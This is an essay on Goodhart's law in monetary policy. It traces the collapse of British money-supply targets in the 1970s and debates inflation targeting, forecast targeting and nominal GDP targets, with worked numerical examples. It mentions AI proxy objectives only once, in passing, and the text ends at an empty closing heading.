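# Inflation targeting as a response to Goodhart's law, and what it suggests for AI objectives

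## Money-supply targets and the breakdown that Goodhart saw

Goodhart's law holds that a regularity observed in past data tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. He had in mind the relationship between the amount of money in an economy and its spending and prices. In the 1970s and early 1980s, several central banks tried to bring inflation down by holding money growth to a set path, and the relationship broke down. From 1990, many central banks set a numerical target for inflation itself. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who train systems to score well on a proxy for what they want, face the same choice of what to target.

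### Instrument, indicator, intermediate target and final goal

A central bank cannot set inflation directly. It sets an instrument, usually a short-term interest rate. Inflation is the final goal, meaning the outcome that policymakers want for its own sake. An intermediate target is a variable between the two that the bank tries to hold on a set path, and in the 1970s the usual choice was money growth. Higher interest rates slow money growth by discouraging borrowing, because banks create deposits when they make loans, and deposits make up most of the money stock. An indicator is a variable that the bank watches for information without committing to any value. Money growth changes from an indicator to an intermediate target when officials move interest rates to bring it back to a set path.

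The case for aiming at money rests on velocity, the ratio of total spending to the stock of money. If M is the money stock, V velocity, P the price level and Y real output, then M × V = P × Y. In growth rates, to a close approximation:

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + real growth

This holds by definition, so it is not evidence about causes. It is useful only with an assumption about velocity. Suppose real output grows by 3 per cent a year and velocity is constant. Money growth of 5 per cent then means inflation of 2 per cent, and a central bank that hits its money target also hits its inflation goal. If velocity instead rises by 4 per cent a year, the same money growth means inflation of 6 per cent. Officials can allow for a steady trend in velocity, but an unforeseen change can make them miss the inflation goal even when they hit the money target.

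British velocity in the 1960s looked stable enough to base policy on. A Treasury minister's written answer in Hansard, the record of Parliament, for 27 April 1970 put national income in 1969 at £45,651 million and the average money stock at £15,733 million, a velocity of 2.90. In the previous five years, velocity had stayed between 2.84 and 2.94.

Behind velocity lies the demand for money, the amount that people and firms choose to hold given their incomes, prices and interest rates. The Bank of England's economists estimated it with equations of this form:

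log M* = a₀ + a₁ log Y + a₂ log P + a₃ log(1 + r)

Here M* is the money that people want to hold and r is the interest rate on other assets. The coefficient a₃ should be negative, because people hold less money when those assets pay more. Each quarter, people close a fixed share of the gap between their actual holdings and M*. If the coefficients stay constant, officials can work out how much money is consistent with the income and prices they hope for.

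### The equations that failed in 1972

Goodhart and Crockett (1970) observed in *The importance of money* that the defining feature of money is that people pay with it, but that this does not cleanly separate money from similar assets. Statisticians therefore publish several measures of money, called monetary aggregates. M1 was a narrow measure that covered cash and bank deposits that customers could draw on at once. M3 was broader and added interest-bearing deposits. A variant, £M3, left out deposits in foreign currencies.

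In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls how the Bank came to trust such equations. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to Britain in the late 1960s, calculated its credit ceilings from an assumed demand for money, and the Bank asked Goodhart to find out whether British demand was predictable. The evidence in 1970 suggested that it was quite stable, for both broad and narrow money. The Bank then used this result to argue for reform. Governments had controlled bank lending directly, with few breaks, since 1939. If the demand for money was stable and responded to interest rates, interest rates could replace those controls.

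The reform, Competition and Credit Control, took effect in September 1971. It removed the ceilings on lending and ended the main banks' agreement to set common interest rates. According to Needham, in *The 1981 Budget*, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) announced a target of 5 per cent real growth in March 1972, and the Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by 20 per cent to keep interest rates from rising much. Officials turned that forecast into an unpublished money-supply target. M3 grew by 27 per cent in the financial year, and by 72 per cent before the government in effect gave up the policy in December 1973.

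Hacche (1974) examined the breakdown for the Bank in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. He re-estimated the equations on data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. If the equations were sound, about one prediction in twenty should miss by more than twice the standard error. The M3 equation missed by that much in eight of the quarters, and each time money had grown faster than predicted. For companies' holdings of M3, the error in one quarter of 1973 exceeded 11 per cent. The M1 equation was badly wrong in only two quarters.

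### Why the link gave way

Before 1971, an agreement among the banks kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant. Goodhart (2014) explains in *Competition and Credit Control* that the historical data therefore contained no information about what would happen if the gap moved. After deregulation, banks bid against one another for large deposits. This made holding M3 more attractive at any given level of income, and velocity fell. Hacche's results support this reading, because the growth of M3 became easier to explain when he included the interest rate on certificates of deposit, a tradable kind of large deposit.

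Banks and their customers also moved funds into and out of M3 for reasons unconnected with spending. At times in 1972 and 1973, deposits paid more than loans cost, so a firm with a good credit line could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. This trade, which officials called the merry-go-round, raised both bank lending and M3 without adding to spending. A Treasury analysis from October 1973, which Goodhart cites, attributed perhaps a third of that year's error in forecasting bank lending to the trade.

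Funds moved the other way under the "corset", a scheme the Bank used on and off from the end of 1973 until June 1980. It penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew past a threshold. Banks responded by moving business into channels that £M3 left out, such as commercial bills and, later, their own foreign branches. Needham writes that the scheme's designers knew its effect on £M3 was cosmetic. When the scheme ended, the business came back. The Bank had forecast that this would add a little over 2 per cent to £M3 in a month, but £M3 rose by nearly 5 per cent.

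Outside shocks would have disturbed the relationship even if no bank had changed its behaviour. Oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, property boomed and crashed, and in 1979 the government raised value added tax from 8 to 15 per cent. On Needham's figures, M3 grew by 9 per cent in the financial year 1975/76 while national income in money terms grew by 26 per cent, so velocity rose by about 16 per cent. Monetarists, who held that money growth drives inflation, argued instead that inflation of over 25 per cent was the delayed result of the surge in M3 in 1972 and 1973. The sequence of events fits this explanation, and it persuaded many British commentators that broad money was the right thing to watch, just as the Bank was losing confidence in it.

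Part of the overshoot was political, because Edward Heath, the prime minister, resisted higher interest rates while he was trying to restrain wages and prices by agreement. This failure to control money is different from a failure of money to predict inflation.

### Published targets in Britain and Canada

Britain published its first money target in July 1976, during a crisis over the value of the pound. By then officials had little statistical basis for one. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, who was a junior economist at the Bank, reports that no usable model of M3 or £M3 existed when the targets began, and that an internal note of 1977 found no simple equation for M3 at all, although M1 still behaved reasonably well. The targets had other uses. They reassured financial markets and restrained public spending, and one Bank director hoped for "a tighter rope round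 the Chancellor's neck". Needham sets targets against outcomes:

| Financial year | Aggregate | Target growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972/73 | M3 | 20% (unpublished) | 27% |
| 1973/74 | M3 | not more than 15% (unpublished) | 25% |
| 1976/77 | £M3 | 9–13% | 8% |
| 1977/78 | £M3 | 9–13% | 16% |
| 1978/79 | £M3 | 8–12% | 11% |
| 1980/81 | £M3 | 7–11% | 8 points over target |

The last row covers Margaret Thatcher's government, which in March 1980 announced falling £M3 targets for four years ahead, against the Bank's advice. Batini and Nelson (2005) point out in *The U.K.'s Rocky Road to Stability* that the Treasury did publish an estimate of the trend in £M3's velocity that year. According to Goodhart, the upward trend had already broken in 1979, though nobody could know it yet. Officials waited several years for the excess money to turn into spending, but it never did. Inflation fell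 from a peak of 21.9 per cent in May 1980 to 12.6 per cent in March 1981 while £M3 ran far above its target range. The narrowest aggregate, M0 (cash and the banks' balances at the Bank), was shrinking in real terms, which suggested that policy was too tight. Output fell by 5.9 per cent in the recession. To meet its £M3 target, the government would have had to raise interest rates further during that recession, but it cut them instead.

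The first British episode is stronger evidence for Goodhart's law than the second. In 1972 the authorities relied on a measured statistical regularity, and it collapsed. The equation for M3 had already failed by 1976, so the later targets tested only a looser belief that fast growth in broad money predicts inflation.

Canada targeted the narrow aggregate, M1. Mishkin's textbook chapter *Monetary Targeting* describes how the Bank of Canada set a gradually falling range for M1 growth from 1975 and began to distance itself from the policy by 1978 out of concern for the exchange rate. It dropped the targets in November 1982, by which time it also doubted M1 as a guide. Its governor, Gerald Bouey, said, "We didn't abandon monetary aggregates, they abandoned us". So narrow money failed as a target in Canada, although it had remained reliable in Britain, where it was not the target. Germany's experience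 suggests that money targets need not fail. Its central bank missed them about half the time over two decades and still kept inflation low. Mishkin attributes this to the bank using the targets mainly to communicate its aims to the public and never treating them as a rigid rule.

### What Goodhart said, and what others made of it

Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. His paper there, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), examined Britain's troubled experience since the 1971 reform. It included the law as an aside: a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers lean on it to control the economy.

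Goodhart has never claimed much for his law. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "some limited empirical observation" and, unlike the economist Robert Lucas's related critique of policy forecasting, on no deeper analysis. He had observed that central banks tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the steadiest past relationship to incomes. The upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could be expected to loosen the relationship for every aggregate, but it seemed to break down worst for the chosen one. That is harder to explain away than a general breakdown. Some of the chosen aggregate's good record will have been luck, but if that luck had simply run out, its relationship to incomes should have been no less steady than the others'.

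Goodhart's encyclopedia entry places the worst failures among aggregates chosen as targets, but his 1997 memoir places them among each central bank's "preferred monetary indicator". The memoir fits the dates better, because published targets began only with Germany in late 1974. Much of what Goodhart had seen by 1975 therefore concerned numbers that central banks favoured and watched, with less pressure on them than his wording suggests. Britain's unpublished target of 1972 is the clearest exception. Even there, banks were responding to the new rules, which the authorities had adopted partly because they trusted the equation. They could not have been responding to the target itself, because they had never seen it.

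These regularities are real. *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a teaching note by Steele (1999), describes a hypothetical government that notices that wedding-ring sales predict births about a year later, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings and have children anyway. The correlation depended on customs that the policy gave people a reason to change.

Most people now know the law from a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it more briefly: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is easier to remember, but it leaves out Goodhart's statistical relationship between two variables, the one officials try to control and the one they hope will move with it. It suggests instead that the measure itself becomes less accurate, as exam results do when teachers teach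 to the test. The corset came close to this, since it made £M3 a less accurate measure of the credit that banks were arranging. In 1972, by contrast, M3 still accurately counted the deposits it was meant to cover, but those deposits had become a less reliable guide to spending.

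## Why targeting inflation itself should escape the law

Modern inflation targeting began with New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, and the country set its first target in 1990. Canada adopted a target in 1991. Britain followed in October 1992 with a target range of 1 to 4 per cent for retail price inflation excluding mortgage interest, according to Gresham College's *Where the Great Experiment went Wrong*. Dan Davies points out in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart was one of the international advisers on drafting the New Zealand Act, and infers that Goodhart cannot have meant his law as an argument against targets in general.

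In a 1999 book that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand quotes, Ben Bernanke, Thomas Laubach, Frederic Mishkin and Adam Posen define inflation targeting by two main features. The authorities announce a numerical target or range for inflation, and they acknowledge that low, stable inflation is the primary long-run goal of monetary policy. Mishkin's later list of features, which Genberg (2002) reproduces in *Inflation Targeting*, includes using many variables, "not just monetary aggregates or the exchange rate", to set interest rates. That feature matters most for Goodhart's law, because it makes money growth an indicator again rather than a target.

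Genberg prefers a narrower definition, under which inflation targeting is only a statement of the objective. By that definition, the German and Swiss central banks were targeting inflation even while they published money targets, because they derived those targets from an inflation goal and switched monetary aggregates as the links with inflation changed.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

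The main scholarly treatment of what the law means for monetary policy is a 2003 chapter by K. Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen in *Central Banking, Monetary Theory and Practice*, a volume of essays in Goodhart's honour. The chapter quotes the sentence containing the law from Goodhart's 1975 Sydney paper, and the blog post *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025) reproduces the quotation. The sentence begins with "Ignoring Goodhart's law", so Goodhart stated the law to set it aside and continue the analysis. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, he cites the chapter as an example of how other people "dignified" the remark.

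The same entry compares the law with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a relationship estimated from past data reflects how people behaved under past policy. When policy changes, people change their behaviour and the relationship shifts. Suppose prices have been stable on average, and firms have hired more workers in years when prices rose unexpectedly. A government might try to reduce unemployment by keeping inflation at 5 per cent. Workers would come to expect 5 per cent inflation and ask for wage rises to match, and the extra hiring would stop. Genberg names belief in a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment as a major reason inflation got out of control after the Second World War.

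Goodhart, too, regards this change of behaviour as the core of his law, but he thinks the law is somewhat more general. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may alter their own conduct or go easy on banks that they know are manipulating the figures. The corset fits this description, since its designers knew that its effect was cosmetic.

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013) that the law is false as Goodhart worded it. Populations that washed their hands more had less infectious disease before governments promoted hand-washing, and they still do. A petrol tax makes people drive less, just as earlier price rises did. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse, so these cases do not refute him, but they illustrate that a regularity survives when the policy leaves its cause intact. The link between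 M3 and spending depended on how banks competed for deposits, which the 1971 reform changed.

### The argument and a worked example

The case for an inflation target rests on three premises:

1. Goodhart's law concerns the relationship between a proxy and a final goal.
2. A bank that targets inflation has no proxy in its target, so it cannot hit the target and miss the goal.
3. Money growth and other variables remain available as indicators, and the bank can discard one that stops predicting inflation.

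If all three hold, the relationship between an indicator and inflation can collapse without the bank missing its goal.

The economist Scott Sumner, who wants central banks to target total spending, relies on the first premise in *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*. A reader had suggested that total spending would lose its significance once the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, targeted it. Sumner replied that the law describes the link between an intermediate target and the policy goal. Davies makes the same point with a thermostat in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, which remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. Davies concludes that a target should be what one cares about, even when something related to it is much easier to measure.

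*Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, an essay from CLU CERF, a forecasting centre at California Lutheran University, retells the standard example of targeting a proxy instead of the goal. Soviet planners got a few giant nails when they rewarded factories for the weight of nails, and millions of tiny ones when they rewarded the number. The essay calls an explicit inflation target an "antidote" to the law for a central bank whose mandate is low and stable inflation.

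The second premise depends on inflation being the final goal, which some economists dispute. The goal must also be something the bank can achieve. Genberg argues that monetary policy can deliver low inflation on average over a year or two, but not a chosen rate of unemployment or real growth. Davies adds that aiming at the right goal does not guarantee success, because people can undermine a system of control in other ways.

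A numerical example shows what the bank gains. Suppose money grows by 6 per cent a year, real output grows by 2 per cent and velocity stays constant. Inflation is then 4 per cent, which is what the bank wants. Now suppose velocity starts growing by 5 per cent a year.

| | Before the change | Bank keeps its money target | Bank keeps its inflation target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money growth | 6% | 6% | 1% |
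| Velocity growth | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Real growth | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Inflation | 4% | 9% | 4% |

The bank with the money target hits it exactly and gets 9 per cent inflation. The bank with the inflation target raises interest rates until money growth falls to 1 per cent. (In practice higher interest rates would also push velocity up a little further, because people would hold less money, and the bank would have to allow for that as well.)

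The two banks would have behaved identically until velocity changed, because the choice of target matters only when the link between money and inflation changes. A bank that revised its money target every time velocity changed would in effect be targeting inflation and using money as an indicator.

### Steering by the forecast

The bank in the example adjusts at once, but interest rates affect inflation only after a long lag. A bank that waits until inflation reaches 9 per cent acts too late to prevent it. A central bank can influence money growth more quickly.

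Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, concluded that an inflation-targeting bank has to set policy by its own inflation forecast, which becomes "an explicit intermediate target". Suppose interest rates take two years to affect inflation and the target is 4 per cent. Officials forecast inflation two years ahead, assuming they leave rates unchanged. If the forecast is 6 per cent, they raise rates by the amount they calculate will bring it down to 4 per cent. At the next meeting they repeat this with new data. A bank that also wants to avoid swings in output brings the forecast back to target more gradually.

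Svensson calls such a commitment a target rule and suggests that it may work better than an instrument rule, which is a fixed formula for the interest rate. The best-known formula, published by John Taylor in 1993, raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation above target, and by half a point for each per cent that output is above its natural level. Genberg reports that Svensson later showed that such a formula is the best policy only if the economy has a particular structure and particular lags. Under a target rule, officials can change how they respond to the data whenever their view of the economy changes.

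Svensson's proposal again gives the bank an intermediate target, its own inflation forecast, so Goodhart's law could apply to it too. Unlike money growth, though, the forecast is an estimate of the goal itself, and the bank can base it on any useful indicator. When officials notice a shift in velocity, they change how they interpret the money figures, and the forecast still estimates inflation. If they set interest rates so that the forecast always equals the target, inflation will miss the target only by their forecasting error. Svensson found that inflation generally varies more when the bank targets money growth instead.

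### Genberg's objection

However, forecasting errors can be large and persistent. Genberg accepts that inflation is a final objective but still thinks inflation targeting could be subject to Goodhart's law. To choose an interest rate, a bank needs an estimate of the transmission mechanism, the chain of effects from that rate to inflation. That estimate consists of statistical regularities in past data, the kind of regularities the law is about.

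The bank influences inflation in several steps, starting with the short-term interest rate it sets. Spending depends mainly on long-term rates adjusted for expected inflation, so the short-term rate must first move those. Lower spending must then lead firms to raise prices more slowly. Higher interest rates also tend to strengthen the currency, which makes imports cheaper and pushes domestic competitors to hold down their prices.

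Any of these links can change. Genberg's examples include financial innovation, online trade that makes it cheaper for firms to change prices, stronger foreign competition and the switch to a new monetary regime. Heavy government borrowing can also raise the interest rate needed to meet the inflation target, and a central bank that overlooks this will set policy too loose. Setting policy by a forecast does not solve the problem, because the forecast and the right response to it both depend on a model of the economy.

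Suppose, for example, that a bank believes each one-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by half a point two years later. It forecasts inflation of 6 per cent and its target is 4 per cent, so it raises rates by 4 points. If the effect has weakened to a quarter of a point, inflation comes out at 5 per cent. Because the bank is targeting inflation itself, officials can see the error and revise their estimate. In the earlier example, the bank with a money target could hit its 6 per cent target every year while inflation stayed at 9 per cent, and it would have no reason under that target to change course.

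Correction is slow because the evidence arrives two years late. Officials must also decide whether the miss came from a weaker effect of interest rates or from a passing shock, such as a jump in oil prices. Genberg therefore advises central banks to keep revising, and he worries that they will settle on a rigid rule such as Taylor's. His objection is less to targeting inflation than to being confident in any fixed method of reaching the target. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, similarly warns in *Inflation targets practice ahead of theory* (2025) that a target is "an objective not a determinant of inflation", and that announcing one does not bring inflation to it.

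Reinhart and Reinhart (2018) counted the struggle of central banks in rich countries to raise inflation to their targets as further confirmation of Goodhart's law. If they are right, the banks' knowledge of how to raise inflation failed, as Genberg had predicted. The banks could still tell from the inflation figures that they were falling short.

### How success hides a working relationship

A correlation can also vanish because policy is working. CLU CERF's essay imagines that economists find a reliable early sign of inflation in the price of anchovies. The Fed would then raise interest rates whenever anchovy prices rose, which would prevent the inflation, so anchovy prices would no longer predict it. The essay uses this to explain why James Stock and Mark Watson, who tested many indicators in 1999, found none that consistently beat the assumption that inflation will stay where it is. Their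 result fits this explanation, but they would have found the same thing if the indicators had never predicted inflation well.

A small model makes the effect exact. Let

inflation = 2 + x − r + e

where x is a source of inflation that the bank can see coming, r is the amount by which the bank's response lowers inflation, and e is a shock that nobody can foresee. Let x and e be independent, with averages of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1. If the bank does nothing, the variance of inflation is 2² + 1² = 5, so its standard deviation is 2.24.

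| Bank's response | Correlation of x with inflation | Standard deviation of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| Offsets half of x (r = x/2) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Offsets all of x (r = x) | 0 | 1.00 |

As the bank's control improves, the correlation between x and inflation falls to zero, although x affects inflation just as strongly in every row. In the last row r has no correlation with inflation either, so a naive analyst would conclude that interest rates don't affect inflation. Economists call this Milton Friedman's thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days while the indoor temperature stays the same, so fuel use and indoor temperature are uncorrelated. Smith points out that this can happen without anyone anticipating the policy or changing their behaviour, which distinguishes it from the Lucas critique.

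The third premise therefore needs a qualification. Before officials discard an indicator, they have to ask whether their own response removed the correlation. If they see the zero in the last row, decide that x no longer works as an indicator and stop responding to it, the economy returns to the first row and the standard deviation of inflation more than doubles. How inflation behaved can help them tell. In Britain the link between M3 and spending broke down while inflation was climbing to over 25 per cent, so successful control cannot have been the cause.

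McLeay and Tenreyro (2018), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, apply this reasoning to the Phillips curve, one of the main links in the transmission mechanism. According to the curve, inflation is higher when output is above its potential, the level the economy can sustain. Many researchers have had trouble finding this relationship in the data. McLeay and Tenreyro assume that it always holds and show that good policy would hide it.

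In a simple version, let π be inflation minus its target and y be output minus potential, in per cent. The Phillips curve is π = κy + u, where u is a shock to costs. The bank uses interest rates to choose the y that minimises π² + λy², where λ is the weight it puts on output. The solution is

π = −(λ/κ) y

so the bank accepts above-target inflation when output is below potential. Take κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25. If costs push inflation up by 2 points, the bank lets output fall 2 per cent below potential, and inflation ends up 1 point above target. A cost shock of −2 leaves output 2 per cent above potential and inflation 1 point below target. A researcher who plots the two outcomes gets a line that slopes down by 0.5, although the true curve slopes up by 0.5.

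One way around the problem is to use regional data, because the Fed sets a single interest rate for the whole United States and cannot offset a boom in one city. McLeay and Tenreyro discuss several such strategies and report evidence of a robust Phillips curve in American data.

Their result makes Genberg's problem harder. A bank that stabilises inflation well produces data with little information about how its instrument works, so it may be slow to notice when the transmission mechanism changes. The Bank of England had a similar problem before 1971, when the gap between lending and deposit rates never moved.

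### Why the bank needs its own forecast

A central bank that doubts its own model might prefer to rely on other people's forecasts. In 2012, Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, suggested something close to this, with the Fed inferring investors' inflation expectations from the prices of inflation-linked bonds and setting policy accordingly. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford had warned in 1997 that if a central bank tries to keep private forecasts strictly at its target, there will usually be no consistent value for those forecasts to settle on.

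The small model shows why. Suppose that private forecasters can see x and the bank cannot. They forecast inflation of F = 2 + x − r. The bank responds to any gap between their forecast and its 2 per cent target by setting r = a(F − 2), where a measures how strongly it reacts. Putting the two together gives

F − 2 = x / (1 + a)

An x of 2 points moves the forecast by 1 point when a is 1, but by only 0.2 points when a is 9. The more strongly the bank responds to the forecast, the less it can learn from it. If the bank held the forecast at exactly 2 per cent, it would see no reason to act. But if it did not act, forecasters who could see x would not predict 2 per cent.

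Smith attributes the difficulty to the difference between unconditional and conditional forecasts. Market prices give an unconditional forecast, because they already include investors' guesses about what the Fed will do. The Fed needs a conditional forecast of inflation for each decision it might take, which its own staff can prepare. Svensson's proposal avoids the circularity by using the bank's forecast instead of the market's. Private forecasts can still serve as one indicator among many, but Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy.

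That model will sometimes be wrong, for the reasons Genberg gives, so an inflation target does not exempt a central bank from Goodhart's law. The bank's indicators may still become unreliable, and so may its estimates of what interest rates do. The goal can survive these failures if officials keep comparing inflation with the target and are free to change their methods when the two diverge. A bank committed to a path for money growth can make the same correction only by abandoning its target.

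## Whether inflation is the final goal, and how the target has performed

An inflation target avoids the problem with money targets only if inflation is what people ultimately want controlled. One reason to doubt this is that the bank targets a published price index, which may misrepresent inflation. Another is that people want stable prices for the sake of their living standards, which can suffer even when prices are stable. Evidence that central banks controlled inflation therefore does not show that controlling it made people better off.

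### The choice of price index

Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods and services, so the result depends on what they include and how they average the price changes. Britain's first target used an index called RPIX, which left out mortgage interest. Mortgage payments go up when the Bank of England raises interest rates, so including them would have meant that a rate rise intended to lower inflation at first pushed measured inflation up. Canada's index does include mortgage interest.

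In December 2003 the British government replaced its target of 2.5 per cent for RPIX with one of 2 per cent for the consumer price index (CPI). The CPI leaves out most of the cost of owning a home, including an allowance for depreciation that had made RPIX rise with house prices. It also mostly uses the geometric mean to average price changes, whereas RPIX used the arithmetic mean for some goods. If one shop doubles the price of a shirt and another halves it, the price ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, a rise of 25 per cent, while their geometric mean is 1, or no change.

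In late 2003 inflation was about 2.5 per cent on RPIX, which was on the old target, and 1.3 per cent on the CPI, which was 0.7 points below the new one, although the prices in the shops were the same. A bank that followed the new figure mechanically would have cut interest rates during a housing boom, but the Bank of England raised them in February 2004.

Such gaps are modest, and officials can allow for them because the methods are public. A government that falsifies the index does more damage. In early 2007 Argentina's government removed the official who ran its consumer price index. For *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) collected prices from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. The online prices roughly matched official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina they rose nearly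 three times as fast as the official index. The IMF censured Argentina over its statistics in 2013.

Argentina had no inflation target at the time, but much of its government debt rose in line with the price index, so reporting lower inflation saved the government money and embarrassment. A target would have given it another reason to understate inflation. The usual protection is to have an independent statistics office compile the index, so that policymakers don't produce the number the public judges them by.

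### The credit boom before 2008

Even an accurate price index measures something that people want partly for the sake of other things. In their November 2026 agreement on monetary policy, the Bank of Canada (2026) and the Canadian government name the well-being of Canadians as the aim, and low, stable and predictable inflation as the best way for monetary policy to serve it. Low inflation is a more dependable means to that aim than money growth was, because high and erratic inflation directly harms people by eroding their savings and making it hard to tell which goods have become scarcer. But people can also lose their jobs and homes in a financial crisis that begins when inflation is low.

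Claudio Borio, then head of the monetary and economic department at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, thinks inflation targeting helped cause such a crisis. In *Whither inflation targeting as a global monetary standard?* (2024), he points to two changes that coincided with the spread of inflation targeting. Deregulation let credit and property prices drive each other up. Meanwhile, China, the former communist countries and other emerging economies joined world trade, adding about 1.6 billion lower-paid workers to the global labour force, which held down prices in rich countries. With inflation low, central banks had no reason under their targets to raise interest rates while debts built up.

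Until the mid-1980s, rising inflation was a sign that a boom could not last, and a typical recession began after a central bank raised interest rates to stop inflation. Borio's averages for 16 advanced economies show that inflation rose little before later recessions, while credit expanded strongly and then contracted. Central banks were slow to see that inflation was no longer a reliable warning. When it came in lower than expected, they tended to conclude that the economy could produce more than they had thought and needed lower interest rates. Cheap credit then fed the next boom, and after the bust the economy needed even lower rates.

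William White, a Canadian economist who also worked at the BIS, argues in *Rethinking Inflation Targeting* (2026) that success makes the problem worse. He says that the more people trust the target, the longer inflation stays near it, and so the longer a credit boom can run before the central bank raises rates. Speculators also take bigger risks if they expect rate cuts after a crash.

The timing of the crises is evidence against blaming inflation targets alone. The first crisis White cites dates from 1990, when New Zealand had just set the first target. The United States, where the 2008 crisis began, did not announce one until 2012. Borio replies that many central banks behaved as if they had targets before they adopted them. The evidence therefore fits the broader criticism that central banks, with or without a formal target, concentrated on inflation and neglected credit.

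### How defenders reply

Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 financial crisis, accepts in *Inflation Targets* (2024) that a central bank may sometimes have to miss its target for a while to make a financial crisis less likely. He sees no conflict between this and inflation targeting, because the aim is stable inflation over long periods.

The Bank of England had already deliberately missed its target to protect jobs. The pound fell sharply in 2007 and 2008, which made imports more expensive, and the Bank let prices rise rather than deepen the recession. From mid-2009 to the end of 2012, consumer prices rose by 12.6 per cent, about 5.5 points more than the target implied. By the end of 2013 inflation was back at 2.0 per cent. The Bank failed for several years as measured by the index, but it may well have been right in terms of the wider goal.

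Other defenders doubt that interest rates are a good tool against credit booms. In *Cost-benefit analysis of leaning against the wind* (2017), Svensson, whose work on forecast targeting shaped the regime, found that raising rates to prevent crises generally does more harm than good. Higher rates raise unemployment at once and lower the chance of a crisis only slightly, and if a crisis comes anyway, it hits an economy that is already weak. Sweden's central bank raised its rate from 0.25 to 2 per cent in 2010 and 2011, partly out of concern about household debt. Inflation then fell to around zero, and by 2015 the bank had cut its rate below zero. Weak demand from the euro area also contributed, so the episode is not conclusive evidence against raising rates to curb debt.

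On this view, regulators should restrain lending and leave interest rates to deal with inflation. White objects that regulation then becomes an excuse to keep rates low for longer. He would keep price stability as a goal, but over a much longer horizon than the usual two years. Central banks would raise rates when credit, money or asset prices grew too fast, even if inflation temporarily fell below target. He would use these variables as indicators, so his plan doesn't recreate the money targets of the 1970s. But like King's flexibility, it gives officials more room to explain away a missed target.

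### When firms aim at 2 per cent too

Inflation might also stop signalling weak demand because firms believe in the target. In *Inflation Targeting and Goodhart's Law*, the economist Bill Woolsey (2012) imagines firms that raise their prices by 2 per cent a year because that is what the central bank wants and what they expect other firms to do.

Suppose total spending normally grows by 4 per cent a year, made up of 2 per cent inflation and 2 per cent real growth. Then demand weakens, and spending grows by only 1 per cent. If firms still raise prices by 2 per cent because they expect the bank to restore demand, real output must fall by 1 per cent. The bank sees inflation on target and does nothing. If it judges the economy's capacity from inflation, it will also conclude that capacity has shrunk, since output fell while inflation stayed at 2 per cent.

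This is Goodhart's law applied to inflation. The bank has controlled inflation but can no longer use it to gauge demand. That wouldn't matter to a bank that cared only about inflation. Woolsey adds that a rule like Taylor's, which also responds to output, limits the damage as long as the bank does not infer potential output from inflation.

Real firms do not behave so uniformly, and in 2021 and 2022 many raised prices far faster than 2 per cent. A weaker version of the effect is still plausible. Borio reports that when inflation is low, most of the movement in the index comes from price changes in particular sectors, and little comes from a component common to all prices. Interest rates work mainly through the common component, so inflation responds less to policy, and people notice it less.

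### The case for nominal GDP

Woolsey's remedy is to target nominal GDP, which is total spending on the economy's output, the P × Y of the equation used to explain velocity. The difference from an inflation target shows up when the economy's ability to produce changes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that monetary policy doesn't affect real growth:

| | Real growth | Inflation if spending grows by 4% | Spending growth needed for 2% inflation |
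|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Oil becomes scarce | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Production becomes cheaper | 4% | 0% | 6% |

When oil becomes scarce, the bank with an inflation target has to reduce spending in an economy that has already stopped growing. In the last row, the same bank has to stimulate an economy that is doing well, which Borio thinks central banks did as cheap imports arrived. The bank with a spending target would have let inflation fall. Flexible inflation targeting narrows the difference between the two banks because it lets a bank return inflation to 2 per cent gradually.

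Woolsey wants to target the level of spending as well, so that the bank makes up for its misses. If spending grew by 1 per cent in a year instead of 4, the bank would aim for about 7 per cent the next year to get back to the original path.

But GDP figures arrive late, and statisticians revise them. On 28 October 2026 the chair of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, said that the estimate of American growth in the first half of the year had risen from 1.8 to 2.4 per cent (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). A 4 per cent target for spending growth would also mean permanently higher inflation if long-run real growth fell from 2 to 1 per cent. And GDP leaves out purchases of existing houses and shares, so a credit boom could raise their prices while nominal GDP stayed on target. Spending, too, is a means to welfare, though Woolsey treats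 it as the sole goal of monetary policy.

### Did targets lower inflation?

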